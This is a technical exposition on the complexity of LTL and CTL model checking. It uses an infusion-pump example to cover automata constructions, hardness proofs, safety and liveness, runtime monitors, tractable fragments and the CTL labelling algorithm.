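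The search takes time linear in the size of the product. Esparza and colleagues divide the graph into strongly connected components, which are maximal groups of states that can all reach one another. An accepting cycle exists exactly when some reachable component contains an accepting state and at least one internal transition. Katoen uses a nested depth-first search, in which one search finds accepting states and a second looks for a path from each one back to itself. Either method takes |K| × 2^O(|φ|) time in total, linear in the model and exponential in the formula.

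### Why polynomial memory is enough

The product can be exponentially large, but an algorithm does not have to store it. Given one consistent set, it can compute the possible next sets from the formula. The search that guesses a path and a cycle, which stores only a few states and a counter, therefore works on the product too, but it must also record which acceptance conditions the cycle has met.

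The path may be very long. *Complexity of LTL Model Checking* (Katoen, 2019) bounds the part before the cycle by |S| × 2^|cl(φ)| steps, where |S| is the number of states in the model and cl(φ) contains the subformulas of φ and their negations. The bound for the cycle is |φ| times as large. But counting the steps takes only about as many bits as the bound has binary digits. With a million model states and 20 subformulas, the product can have about 10¹² states, yet the algorithm can store one of them in 40 bits.

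By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can do the same work without guessing, using at most the square of the memory. Swapping its "yes" and "no" answers takes no extra memory, so it can also prove that no violation exists, and LTL model checking is therefore in PSPACE.

Savitch's method saves memory by repeatedly recomputing results, which would be far too slow in practice. The checker SPIN instead generates the product on the fly, as the search reaches new states, and stops at the first accepting cycle, so it may find a counterexample after generating only a small part of the product. But if the formula holds, the search has to cover every reachable state.

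The same construction can check whether a specification is satisfiable before anyone builds a model. A formula is satisfiable if some run of some model satisfies it, which is true exactly when its automaton has a reachable accepting cycle. FG alarm ∧ GF ¬alarm is unsatisfiable, because the alarm cannot sound forever from some point on and also be silent infinitely often. Satisfiability is also PSPACE-complete.

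### A short formula that needs a large automaton

A better translation might conceivably avoid the exponential growth, but Katoen's 2007 lecture gives a family of formulas for which no translation can. Applied to the pump, the n-th formula requires the dosing pattern of the first n steps to repeat exactly in the next n. Writing Xⁱ for i "next" operators in a row, the formula is the conjunction of

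Xⁱ dosing ↔ Xⁿ⁺ⁱ dosing, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The formula contains 2n² − n "next" operators when written out in full, so its length is polynomial in n. Yet every Büchi automaton for it has at least 2ⁿ states.

To prove this, take any pattern w of n steps, each with or without a dose. There are 2ⁿ such patterns. The automaton must accept the run w, then w again, then no doses. Let q(w) be the state the automaton reaches after the first w on some accepting run. If two different patterns w and v led to the same state, the automaton could read w and then continue as it would after the first v. It would accept w followed by v, although the pattern did not repeat. The states q(w) must therefore all be different, so the automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states. For n = 20, a formula with 780 "next" operators needs an automaton with more than a million states.

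The checker negates the specification first, so this blow-up occurs when a manufacturer requires that the pattern *not* repeat. If theSPECIFICATION instead requires the pattern to repeat, a small automaton is enough, because it has to detect only a failure to repeat. It guesses one of the first n steps, records whether the pump dosed then, and compares that with the step n later. This takes about 3n states, or some 60 for n = 20.

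Kupferman describes another translation that shows more clearly where the exponential comes from. It starts with an alternating automaton, which can split into several copies that must all accept the rest of the run, and which needs only about one state per subformula. For GF idle, one copy keeps running forever, and at every step when the pump is not idle it starts another copy that waits for idle. The growth comes from converting this to an ordinary Büchi automaton, where each state must record all the active copies. For LTL, an alternating automaton with n states becomes a Büchi automaton with at most about n × 2ⁿ states. Some applications need a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger again.

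### Why checking itself is hard

The repetition formulas show only that some automata must be large. An algorithm that never built an automaton might still be fast, so the hardness of model checking needs separate proofs.

The simpler one uses the NP-complete Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a directed graph has a path that visits every node exactly once. The RWTH Aachen slides turn the graph into a model by labelling each node with its own name, allowing runs to start at any node, and adding a trap state that every node can enter and no run can leave. For each node v, the formula F v ∧ G(v → X G ¬v) requires a run to visit v exactly once. A run that satisfies the conjunction of these formulas follows a Hamiltonian path and then enters the trap. The graph therefore has such a path exactly when the model violates the negated conjunction. This makes LTL model checking coNP-hard.

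Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that it is also PSPACE-hard. Their proof encodes any Turing machine that uses a polynomial number of memory cells, P, on its input. In the slides' version, the model is a ring with positions 0 to P. Between positions i − 1 and i, a run passes through a state that gives the symbol in cell i and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state. After position P, the run returns to 0. Each lap describes the machine's entire memory at one moment.

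The model allows any sequence of laps, valid or not, and the formula selects the genuine computation. It requires that the first lap contain the input, that the machine read exactly one cell in each lap, that each lap follow from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that some lap contain an accepting state. A lap takes 2P + 1 steps, so 2P + 1 nested "next" operators refer to the same cell one lap later. That cell's new contents depend only on its old contents and those of its two neighbours. The machine accepts its input exactly when some run satisfies the formula.

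Encoding a machine with ten internal states, three symbols and 100 cells takes a model of only 3,401 states, although there are more than 10¹⁵¹ possible laps. The computation may last for exponentially many laps, but the formula only has to describe a single step, with G in front.

Using fewer atomic propositions does not make the problem easier. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2017) adapts the encoding to use only one proposition. It replaces each state that describes a cell with a chain of states, and the position in the chain where the proposition is true indicates the cell's contents. Demri and Schnoebelen had already proved by a different method that one proposition is enough to make the problem this hard. By contrast, satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic can be checked in polynomial time once the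 number of propositions is fixed. Restricting LTL's temporal operators makes the problem easier in some cases.

### Short formulas and large models

In 1985 Lichtenstein and Pnueli defended the exponential running time by arguing that formulas are short and that the time grows only linearly with the much larger model. This is still the usual defence. Kupferman and Esparza et al. agree, adding that the exponential blow-up rarely occurs in practice and that the linear dependence on the model makes LTL checking difficult.

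Ordinary requirements support this view. A two-state automaton can find a violation of G(alarm → F idle) by guessing which alarm violates it and confirming that the pump is never idle from then on. The formulas above are hard because they compare many separate steps or describe a whole computer, which few safety requirements do.

A checker can also handle a long list of requirements by taking each one separately, because a model satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies each part. Ten formulas with ten subformulas each produce at most about 10 × 2¹⁰ consistent sets when checked separately, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ or more when checked together.

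Assumptions about the environment are harder to handle because they cannot be split up this way. Suppose a requirement for a ward of twenty pumps depends on the staff resetting every pump fairly. The formula then has the form "if all twenty fairness assumptions hold, so does the requirement". Each assumption, GF alarm → GF idle for one pump, adds four temporal subformulas, so all twenty can multiply the bound by 2⁸⁰. A checker can avoid most of this increase by handling fairness in the cycle search instead of in the formula, but that does not work for every kind of assumption.

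The argument also depends on what counts as the size of the model. For a fixed formula, LTL model checking, like that for CTL and CTL*, is NL-complete in the size of an explicit graph but PSPACE-complete in the size of a concurrent program's description. The hardness proof for EF accept also applies to LTL, because the LTL formula G ¬accept holds exactly when EF accept fails.

*Complexity Results for Model Checking* (Cheng, 1995) shows that the problem stays in PSPACE when the formula varies as well. The result covers any system description whose state graph is at most exponentially larger than the description. One example is a Petri net, which models a system as tokens moving between places. If each of n places can hold at most K tokens, the net can have up to (K + 1)ⁿ states. The path-guessing algorithm still works because it needs only polynomial memory to store a state and to test whether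 one state leads to another.

The time bound is the product of two exponentials, one from the program and one from the formula. For the ward, each additional pump triples the number of states, while each additional subformula at most doubles the number of consistent sets. Twenty pumps have about 3.5 billion joint states, whereas a requirement with five subformulas has at most 32 consistent sets. Lichtenstein and Pnueli were therefore right that the formula is seldom the main reason checking takes long, but a running time linear in the state graph can still be exponential in the program that the engineers wrote.

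## Safety formulas: searching for a finite violation

LTL model checking needs a cycle search because some violations, such as an alarm that never stops, occur only in infinite runs. A violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps, so a checker can search for those steps and ignore cycles. Suppose that no alarm may last more than two steps. An automaton that detects violations counts consecutive alarm steps and accepts when it reaches three. On the three-state pump, it accepts after idle, dosing, alarm, alarm, alarm. This finite sequence is a complete counterexample, because nothing the pump does later can undo the violation.

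### Bad prefixes and reachability

Every run that violates a safety property begins with a bad prefix, such as the five states above. A good prefix is a finite sequence whose every continuation satisfies the property. A property is a co-safety property if every sequence that satisfies it begins with a good prefix. The negation of a safety formula is a co-safety formula.

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi 2010, first presented in 1999) takes the product of the model and an automaton that reads finite sequences and accepts bad prefixes. The model violates the formula exactly when the product has a reachable accepting state. Any path to such a state can be extended to an infinite run, because every state of a Kripke structure has a successor.

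The gain is modest if the checker stores states one by one, since the cycle search also takes linear time. Symbolic checkers, which store whole sets of states in a compact form, gain more. To test reachability, they start from the initial states and keep adding successors until nothing new appears. To find a cycle, they must nest one such computation inside another, which takes quadratic time in the worst case. Kupferman and Vardi describe this nested computation as often infeasible.

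Safety properties also make fairness assumptions unnecessary. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) points out that all fair runs of a program satisfy a safety property exactly when all its runs do. If an unfair run violates the property, the program can continue fairly after the bad prefix, and the resulting fair run violates it too. This holds only if a fair continuation always exists, as it does for the pump. A checker for a ward of twenty pumps can therefore drop the twenty fairness assumptions that could multiply the time bound by 2⁸⁰.

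### Tight and fine automata

Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton tight if it accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a formula, and fine if it accepts only bad prefixes and at least one from every violating run. A fine automaton may detect a violation a few steps late, but this does not matter in model checking because the model's runs never end.

A tight automaton can be much larger than a fine one. In a version of their example, an operator can tell the pump to change its access code, and the n-bit code that follows the first such instruction must not have occurred before. If all 2ⁿ codes have already occurred, the instruction completes a bad prefix, because no unused code is left. A tight automaton has to accept at that point, so its states must record which codes have occurred. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets, a number with 309 digits for n = 10, although an LTL formula of length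 proportional to n² can express the requirement. A fine automaton can wait for the next code. It guesses which earlier code the operator will reuse, stores its n bits and compares them with the new code, which takes a few thousand states for n = 10.

An LTL formula of length n has a tight automaton with at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, and some formulas require at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)). The upper bound comes from building a Büchi automaton for the formula, which may already have exponentially many states, and then tracking the set of states it could be in. The sequence read so far is a bad prefix when the Büchi automaton can accept no continuation from any state in that set.

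### Three kinds of safety formula

How easy it is to build a small fine automaton depends on how the formula is written. Kupferman and Vardi treat the negated formula as an obligation that a violating run must meet. The obligation X p becomes the obligation p at the next step. F p ends when p is true and otherwise carries over to the next step. A conjunction creates an obligation for each part, and a disjunction creates one for either part. A bad prefix is informative if every obligation can end within it. Testing this takes time proportional to the prefix length times the formula length.

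| Kind of formula | Informative bad prefixes | Example | Simpler equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally safe | Every bad prefix is informative. | G p | none needed |
| Accidentally safe | Some bad prefixes are not informative, but every violating run has one that is. | G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)) | G p |
| Pathologically safe | Some violating run has none. | [G(q ∨ FG p) ∧ G(r ∨ FG ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r | G q ∨ G r |

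In the accidentally safe example, q cannot be both true and false at the next step, so the first state where p is false completes a bad prefix. The negated formula still includes a condition on q at the next step, so the shortest informative prefix is one state longer.

In the pathologically safe example, a run on which q and r each fail at some point could satisfy the formula only if p eventually stayed true forever and also eventually stayed false forever. That is impossible, so every such run violates the formula. But no finite prefix can meet the obligations, because that would require showing that p is true infinitely often or false infinitely often.

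To detect informative prefixes, Kupferman and Vardi start from the alternating automaton for the negated formula and require every copy to finish. Converting this to a nondeterministic automaton causes a single exponential increase in size, as does converting to a Büchi automaton. The resulting automaton is tight for intentionally safe formulas and fine for accidentally safe ones, but it can miss violations of pathologically safe ones. If the search finds nothing, the checker must therefore test whether the formula is pathologically safe, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. If it is, Kupferman and Vardi suggest telling the user that the specification is needlessly complicated, and returning to the cycle search if the user wants to keep it.

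They left open whether every safety formula has a fine automaton of feasible size. In 2006 Kupferman and Lampert proved in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* that every safety formula has one whose size is at most singly exponential in the formula's length. Their method counts how often the Büchi automaton for the negated formula visits accepting states. Suppose this automaton has m accepting states and the automaton for the formula itself has k states. If the first automaton visits accepting states more than m × k times while reading a finite sequence, that sequence is a bad prefix.

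Suppose, for contradiction, that the sequence could still be continued to satisfy the formula. The second automaton could then read it too. With so many visits to accepting states, the two automata must be in the same pair of states at two different visits. Repeating the stretch between those visits forever produces a run that both automata accept, since the automaton for a safety formula accepts anything it can read forever. This is impossible because no run satisfies both a formula and its negation.

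The counter greatly increases the number of states in the fine automaton, but the increase is not doubly exponential. If both automata have 1,000 states and the first has 100 accepting states, the fine automaton has about 100 million states.

### Recognising a safety formula

Sistla proved that deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof uses the formula f ∨ F q, where f is any formula and q is a proposition that does not occur in f. If f is true of every run, so is f ∨ F q, which makes it trivially a safety formula. Otherwise, some run violates f and never makes q true. This run violates f ∨ F q but has no bad prefix, because q could always become true later. Deciding whether f ∨ F q is a safety formula therefore also decides whether f is true of every run, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

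Specification writers can avoid the test by restricting the formulas they use. An LTL formula is in positive normal form if negation applies only to atomic propositions. If it also uses no temporal operators except G and X, it is a safety formula. Every deadline counted in steps can be written this way. For example, G(¬alarm ∨ X ¬alarm ∨ XX ¬alarm) means that no alarm lasts more than two steps.

Sistla's theorem also allows weak until, W, which works like U except that the second condition need never become true. Replacing U with W in the earlier requirement (¬alarm) U dosing keeps only its safety part. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) gives the current form of the fragment, which uses X, G, W and the related operator "release". Kupferman and Vardi proved that formulas in this fragment are never pathologically safe, so a checker can skip the test for pathological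 safety.

### Why the complexity class stays the same

Checking safety formulas is still PSPACE-complete, and a small change to the hardness proof for LTL model checking shows that it is hard. That proof encodes a Turing machine, using a formula that requires the machine to follow its rules in every lap and to accept in some lap. If the formula instead requires the machine to follow its rules until it accepts, a finite prefix is enough to satisfy it. The negation, which is the specification to be checked, is then a safety formula, and checking it still determines whether the machine accepts.

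Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, also found that for most of the safety fragments they studied, deciding whether some infinite run satisfies a formula, or whether every infinite run does, is PSPACE-complete, as for full LTL. Deciding whether some finite run satisfies a safety formula is only NP-complete. If a finite run satisfies such a formula, every beginning of that run does too, so the algorithm only has to look for a one-step run that satisfies it.

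### Turning liveness into safety

A checker that can only test reachability can still check liveness if the model is extended. Schuppan (2006), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking to Find Shortest Counterexamples*, presents a method for this developed with Biere and Artho. An added component saves a copy of the current state at a nondeterministically chosen moment, then reports a violation if the system visits an accepting state and later returns to the saved state. For the requirement GF idle, it can save the product state in which the pump is in alarm and will never be idle again. If the pump stays in alarm for one more step, the current state matches the saved one, so the checker finds the endless alarm using only reachability.

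The method squares the number of states, so the 3.5 billion states of the twenty-pump ward become about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The description of the system only doubles, however, because each variable needs one saved copy, and the longest shortest path between states grows only by a small constant factor. A symbolic checker can sometimes benefit from this. In Schuppan's experiments, the method was feasible on complex examples and sometimes found violations faster than the standard search, in one case exponentially faster.

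### Monitoring a running system

A run-time monitor checks one run as it happens and needs no world model. A standard LTL monitor gives the verdict "true" after a good prefix, "false" after a bad prefix and "inconclusive" otherwise. For (¬alarm) U dosing, the verdict is inconclusive while the pump stays idle, becomes true at the first dose, and becomes false if an alarm comes first. For GF idle, the verdict is always inconclusive. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls a prefix "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a definite verdict.

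To report every violation as early as possible, a monitor must recognise all bad prefixes, as a tight automaton does. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a doubly exponential size for monitors built from LTL formulas in the standard way. A monitor can avoid building the whole automaton by rewriting the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (2026) analyses this method for finite runs. Each step then needs satisfiability checks, which are in PSPACE, to determine whether the verdict can still change. If the formula is known to be a safety formula, the monitor can skip one of these checks, because a violation cannot be undone.

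A monitor that detects only informative prefixes needs fewer computational resources, but it may report a violation late, and if the formula is pathologically safe, it may never report it. Kupferman and Lampert suggest using their count of accepting states to catch those missed violations too.

Monitors that miss some states can also raise false alarms. If a monitor misses the idle step between two doses, it wrongly reports a violation of G(dosing → X ¬dosing). Sistla showed that such false alarms cannot happen with positive formulas whose only temporal operator is G, if the monitor sees the first state. A run that satisfies such a formula still satisfies it after any states other than the first are deleted.

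### Formulas about finite runs

Some systems end, such as a program that controls a single infusion. LTL over finite traces (LTLf) uses LTL's operators but interprets them over finite sequences. X p is false at the last step because no step follows, so ¬X true holds only at the last step.

*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that checking controllers generated by software from LTLf specifications is PSPACE-complete if the controllers terminate and EXPSPACE-complete if they run forever. A run of a non-terminating controller satisfies the formula when at least one of its finite prefixes does. Since PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, non-terminating controllers are provably harder to check in the worst case.

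The extra complexity arises because a counterexample must fail the formula at every prefix. A short formula can compare an earlier part of the run with the last few steps of a prefix, and since each prefix ends at a different place, checking every prefix covers all such comparisons. Bansal and colleagues use this to encode a Turing machine whose memory has exponentially many cells. The obvious LTL formula needs exponentially many "next" operators to follow a cell from one step of the computation to the following one. The LTLf formula instead compares a cell with the one at the end of the prefix and checks that their binary addresses match. Because of the extra complexity, they recommend generating controllers that terminate.

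Using finite runs, where the system allows it, also speeds up checking in experiments. *ATL*AS* (2025) compares checkers for the strategic abilities of agents in multi-agent systems, and the checkers for finite runs were often several orders of magnitude faster than those for infinite runs. The automata for finite runs were usually far smaller than their worst-case bounds, while those for infinite runs could remain large.

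For a system that never stops, the complexity of checking a specification can depend on whether its formula uses future or past operators. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) builds specifications for infinite runs out of statements about finite prefixes. "Every finite prefix satisfies φ" is a safety property, and "some finite prefix satisfies φ" is a co-safety property. If φ can be any LTLf formula, checking these specifications is EXPSPACE-complete in general. The safety form alone needs only polynomial memory, because a violation is a single prefix that satisfies ¬φ, and a nondeterministic automaton of singly exponential size can detect it. If φ uses only past operators, such as "yesterday" and "since", checking is PSPACE-complete for the whole logic, because the deterministic automaton for φ is at most exponential instead of doubly exponential. Past operators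 make it easy to require that no alarm come before the first dose, since the formula only has to state that if a prefix ends in alarm, a dose occurred earlier. The two kinds of formula can express the same properties, but translating a formula from one to the other can make it exponentially longer.

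## Which restrictions make LTL tractable

Most requirements use only a few of LTL's operators, so they may be easier to check than the PSPACE-completeness of the full logic suggests. In 1985 Sistla and Clarke studied how the complexity changes when formulas can use only some of the temporal operators. If F is the only temporal operator, combined with "and", "or" and "not", the checking problem is NP-complete. With F and X, or with U, it is PSPACE-complete.

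Sistla and Clarke ask whether at least one run satisfies the formula, whereas an engineer usually wants to know whether all runs do. A requirement fails exactly when some run satisfies its negation, so with F alone the question about all runs is coNP-complete. Where the complexity is NL or PSPACE, it is the same for both versions. Most later work keeps Sistla and Clarke's version, so to apply those results to a requirement, one must first negate it, which swaps F with G and "and" with "or".

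### Restricting the Boolean operators

None of Sistla and Clarke's fragments has a known polynomial-time algorithm. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) identifies many fragments that do, by restricting the Boolean operators too. Emil Post's 1941 classification reduces the infinitely many sets of Boolean operators to seven cases for this problem. The table gives part of the result. "NL" means NL-complete, and the other entries are lower bounds.

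| Temporal operators | No Boolean operator, or only "not" | "and" | "or" | "and", "or" | "and", "or", "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | NL | NL | NL | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| F | NL | NP-hard | NL | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| G | NL | NL | NL | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| F, G | NL | NP-hard | NL | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| F, X | NL | NP-hard | NL | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| G, X | NL | NL | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
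| U | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |

The only Boolean operators that affect tractability are those that combine statements about time. A condition on a single state, such as "dosing and not alarm", adds almost no computation, because the checker can evaluate it in every state beforehand and store the result as a new label.

Every LTL fragment that Bauland and colleagues showed to be tractable is in NL, the complexity class that contains graph search, and nearly all the others are at least NP-hard.

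The simplest tractable fragment allows only F, G, X and "not". Each formula is a sequence of operators applied to one proposition, and the sequence can be shortened. FF p is equivalent to F p, FGF p to GF p, and GFG p to FG p, and the X operators can all move to the front. Every formula therefore reduces to some number of X operators, then nothing, F, G, FG or GF, and then a proposition or its negation. For example, GFGGFX alarm becomes X GF alarm. To find a run that satisfies it, the checker takes one step and then looks for a reachable alarm state that lies on a cycle. The three-state pump has such a state because it can stay in alarm.

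### Why F with "and" is hard but G with "or" is easy

Suppose a pump has m backup sensors and at least one must never fail. The requirement is G ¬fail₁ ∨ … ∨ G ¬failₘ, so the checker looks for a run that satisfies F fail₁ ∧ … ∧ F failₘ. Along each run, it has to track which sensors have already failed, and there are 2ᵐ possible sets of failed sensors.

Sistla and Clarke proved that deciding whether a model has a run satisfying a formula of this kind is NP-hard. They encoded 3SAT, the problem of choosing truth values for variables so that every clause is true. Each clause has up to three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₄ is false". The model is a chain with a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable, and a run passes through one of the two. A state has the label bⱼ if assigning that value to its variable makes clause j true. A run then satisfies F b₁ ∧ … ∧ F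 bₘ exactly when the values along it make every clause true.

Bauland and colleagues were surprised to find that finding one run that satisfies a formula built from G and "or" is NL-complete, even with F added. The fragment built from F and "and" is hard, and negating one of its formulas gives a formula built from G and "or". The hardness does not carry over, because negation also exchanges "some run" with "every run".

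To check G(idle ∨ F dosing ∨ G alarm), the checker guesses at each step which of the three parts is true. If it guesses idle, it checks the current label and moves on. If it guesses F dosing, it follows a path to a dosing state, and F dosing is true at every step on the way. If it guesses G alarm, that part stays true forever, so the checker can drop the rest of the formula and search only for an infinite path on which alarm always holds. It stores only the current state, its place in the formula and a few counters. Adding X breaks this method, because the checker may then have to store several conditions that must hold at different steps, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

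### Until without any Boolean operator

U is NP-hard even if the formula contains no "and", "or" or "not". Bauland and colleagues proved this with a similar encoding of 3SAT. They put m entrance states, one per clause, before the choices of truth values. The i-th entrance state has the labels a₁ to aᵢ, and every state for a truth value has all the labels a₁ to aₘ, along with the labels b₁ to bₘ for the clauses it makes true. For three clauses the formula is

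((true U (a₁ U b₁)) U (a₂ U b₂)) U (a₃ U b₃).

Neither a₃ nor b₃ is true at the first entrance state, so a₃ U b₃ is false there. The outermost U can then be true only if its left operand is true at that state and a₃ U b₃ becomes true later. The same argument applies to the next U inwards, so the run must reach b₁, b₂ and b₃, just as if the formula had joined three conditions with "and".

U can also force a run to be very long. Bauland and colleagues built models and U formulas, again without Boolean operators, for which every satisfying run goes round a loop exponentially many times. An algorithm that guesses and checks a short run would miss them. Their paper leaves open whether these fragments are easier than PSPACE.

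### The exclusive-or cases

Bauland and colleagues left six sets of temporal operators unclassified for formulas whose only Boolean operator is exclusive or (xor), which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. Each set contains F or G, with or without X, but neither U nor the past operator "since". With X alone the problem is easy, because X(p xor q) is equivalent to X p xor X q. The truth of the whole formula then depends only on whether an odd number of facts hold at fixed steps, which the checker can track with a single bit that flips for each fact that holds. F does not distribute over xor. If p and q are true at different steps, F(p xor q) is true, but F p xor F q is false.

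*The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic*, a companion classification, also leaves exclusive or unclassified. Apart from that case, the boundary is much simpler for satisfiability than for model checking, because satisfiability becomes hard exactly when the allowed operators can express "p and not q". Formulas with only "and", "or" and temporal operators are always satisfiable, because a run on which every proposition is always true satisfies them. This argument doesn't carry over to model checking, because the model may contain no such run.

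Later progress on exclusive or has been in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. *When Symmetry Yields NP-Hardness* (Krebs and Meier, 2025) refuted a 2010 conjecture by proving that satisfiability with exclusive or is NP-hard for a modal logic with two symmetric relations between states. The proof relies on returning to earlier states, so it does not carry over to LTL, whose future operators only look forward.

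### Few propositions and shallow nesting

Engineers' formulas rarely nest temporal operators more than two deep, or three with fairness, and this is often given as the reason LTL tools work. *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) tests that explanation by bounding the nesting depth and the number of propositions. Formulas may use all Boolean operators, and every entry except "P" means the problem is complete for that class.

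| Restriction | F | F, X | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Two propositions | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| One proposition | P | PSPACE | P |
| Depth at most 2 | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| Depth 1 | NP | NP | NP |
| Fixed depth and fixed number of propositions | NL | NL | NL |

Limiting the number of propositions helps little because a chain of states can replace a single state and list the truth values of its propositions one after another, as in Rybakov and Shkatov's encoding. Demri and Schnoebelen's chains have 2n + 2 states for n propositions, and the formula uses X operators to refer to the position for each proposition.

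Without X, formulas can express how often a proposition changes but not how many steps it stays true. A formula with one proposition and nesting depth k cannot distinguish k alternations between true and false from k + 1. The checker therefore has only a few patterns of alternation to try, which is why this case is in P.

A fixed depth makes F with X easier because the checker can eliminate X. It replaces each state with records of that state and the next k states, one for each possible path, so that "p is true two steps from now" becomes a label. In a model with two successors per state, this multiplies the number of states by 2ᵏ, or four for k = 2. There is no similar shortcut for U. Demri and Schnoebelen found that barring temporal operators from the left side of U left the complexity unchanged in every case they studied, although some researchers had hoped it would make U easier.

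The result in the last row of the table has little practical value, although it looks like the explanation practitioners wanted. Its proof relies on the fact that a given depth and number of propositions allow only finitely many essentially different formulas. With three propositions, there are already 256 without temporal operators, and the bound for depth 1 is doubly exponential in the square of 256. Demri and Schnoebelen concluded that their results do not formally justify the belief that practical specifications are simple.

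### Parameterised complexity

A less demanding goal is an algorithm that runs in time f(k) × nᶜ, where k is a small parameter. In the discussion of state explosion, k was the number of components, but here it is a different parameter. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. LTL model checking is fixed-parameter tractable in the length of the formula, because it can be solved in time linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula. Lück and Meier (2015) looked for a less restrictive parameter in *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations*, using the version of the problem that concerns all runs.

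Lück and Meier considered nesting depth, the number of propositions, and treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Many hard graph problems become easy when treewidth is small. They applied treewidth to both the model and a graph of the formula's structure.

Almost none of the restrictions studied make LTL model checking tractable. With F as the only temporal operator, the problem stays coNP-complete even if the formula has no nesting, each state has at most two successors and the model has a treewidth of at most three. The chain of binary choices that encodes 3SAT meets all these conditions. With U, or with both F and X, the problem stays PSPACE-complete even when nesting, branching and the model's treewidth are all bounded by certain constants.

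Besides formula length, the one exception to intractability is the fragment whose only temporal operator is X, with nesting depth and branching as the parameters. A formula of depth 10 depends only on the first ten steps after the start, so in a model with two successors per state the checker can try all 1,024 paths. As a next step, Lück and Meier suggested bounding the treewidth of both the model and the formula together.

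### Checking a single run

LTL is hard to check only when the model has many runs. A single run, such as a pump's log or a sample from a simulator, is easy to check. The checker evaluates the subformulas from the smallest to the largest, working backwards through the log. At each step, p U q is true if q is true, or if p is true and p U q is true at the next step. A day's log with one entry per second has 86,400 steps, so a formula with 20 subformulas takes about 1.7 million evaluations. For an infinite run that ends in a repeating cycle, the checker goes through the cycle a second time.

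Demri and Schnoebelen noted that the exact complexity of checking a single path against an LTL formula was unknown. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) presents an efficient parallel algorithm for this problem that also handles past operators and deadlines counted in steps. Adding regular expressions makes the problem P-complete, so parallel processing probably cannot speed it up much.

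*On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (Bundala and Ouaknine, 2013) proves that adding exclusive or has the same effect. It also explains why the exact complexity of path checking is hard to settle: any further progress would give faster algorithms for evaluating a certain class of circuits.

The log must list each step of the run explicitly. *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* (2014) cites a proof that checking LTL is PSPACE-complete when the run is compressed into a short program that generates it. Thirty instructions that each double the previous sequence can describe a run of more than a billion steps, just as a short list of components can describe a very large state graph.

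### Separate and combined requirements

Common requirements take little computation to check one at a time. The negations of G ¬(dosing ∧ alarm), GF idle and FG ¬alarm each consist of temporal operators applied to a single state condition, so they belong to the easiest fragment. The negation of G(alarm → F idle) is F(alarm ∧ G ¬idle), which needs only a two-state automaton even though it belongs to an NP-hard fragment. That fragment is hard only because it also contains formulas that combine arbitrarily many conditions.

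How a specifier combines requirements matters more than which operators each one uses. The checker can split the conjunction "none of the twenty sensors ever fails" into twenty separate searches, but for the disjunction "at least one of the twenty sensors never fails" it may have to track about a million sets of failed sensors. Long lists of assumptions cause the same problem, though some kinds are easier to handle, such as the "infinitely often" conditions used in GR(1), a fragment designed for synthesising controllers.

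Engineers can sometimes avoid the extra computation by checking a stronger requirement. If they expect sensors 1 and 2 to be the most reliable, they can check that at least one of those two never fails. The checker then tracks only four sets, and a proof of the stronger requirement also establishes the original one. A counterexample may not violate the original requirement, because one of the other eighteen sensors may still have worked throughout.

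## CTL: polynomial time, and what fairness and CTL* add

An LTL checker has to consider sets of subformulas because the truth of a subformula depends on the run. When the pump is dosing, X idle is true on runs that return to idle next and false on runs that go into alarm. In CTL, a path quantifier precedes every temporal operator, so the truth of a subformula depends only on the state. EX idle is true in the dosing state because some run returns to idle next. A checker can therefore evaluate one subformula at a time and label every state with the result. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the formula, rather than exponentially.

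### The labelling algorithm

The algorithm of Clarke and colleagues works through the subformulas from shortest to longest and labels each state with those that are true there. When it reaches a formula, it has already labeled the states for that formula's parts.

- For "not" and "and", it reads the labels already on the state.
- For EX p, it labels a state if at least one successor has the label p. For AX p, all successors must have it.
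- For E[p U q], it labels the states where q is true. It then works backwards along the transitions and labels each predecessor where p is true, until it finds no more.
- For A[p U q], it runs a depth-first search. It labels a state if q is true there, or if p is true there and all the successors get the label. If the search comes back to a state that it has not finished with, it has found a cycle on which q never becomes true, so the formula is false in that state.

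The other operators reduce to these. EF p is E[true U p], and AG p is ¬EF ¬p, so AG EF idle becomes ¬EF ¬EF idle. The table lists the states that receive each label, first for the original pump and then for the altered pump, which has no reset button and so cannot leave alarm.

| Subformula | Pump | Pump without a reset button |
|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | idle |
| EF idle | idle, dosing, alarm | idle, dosing |
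| ¬EF idle | none | alarm |
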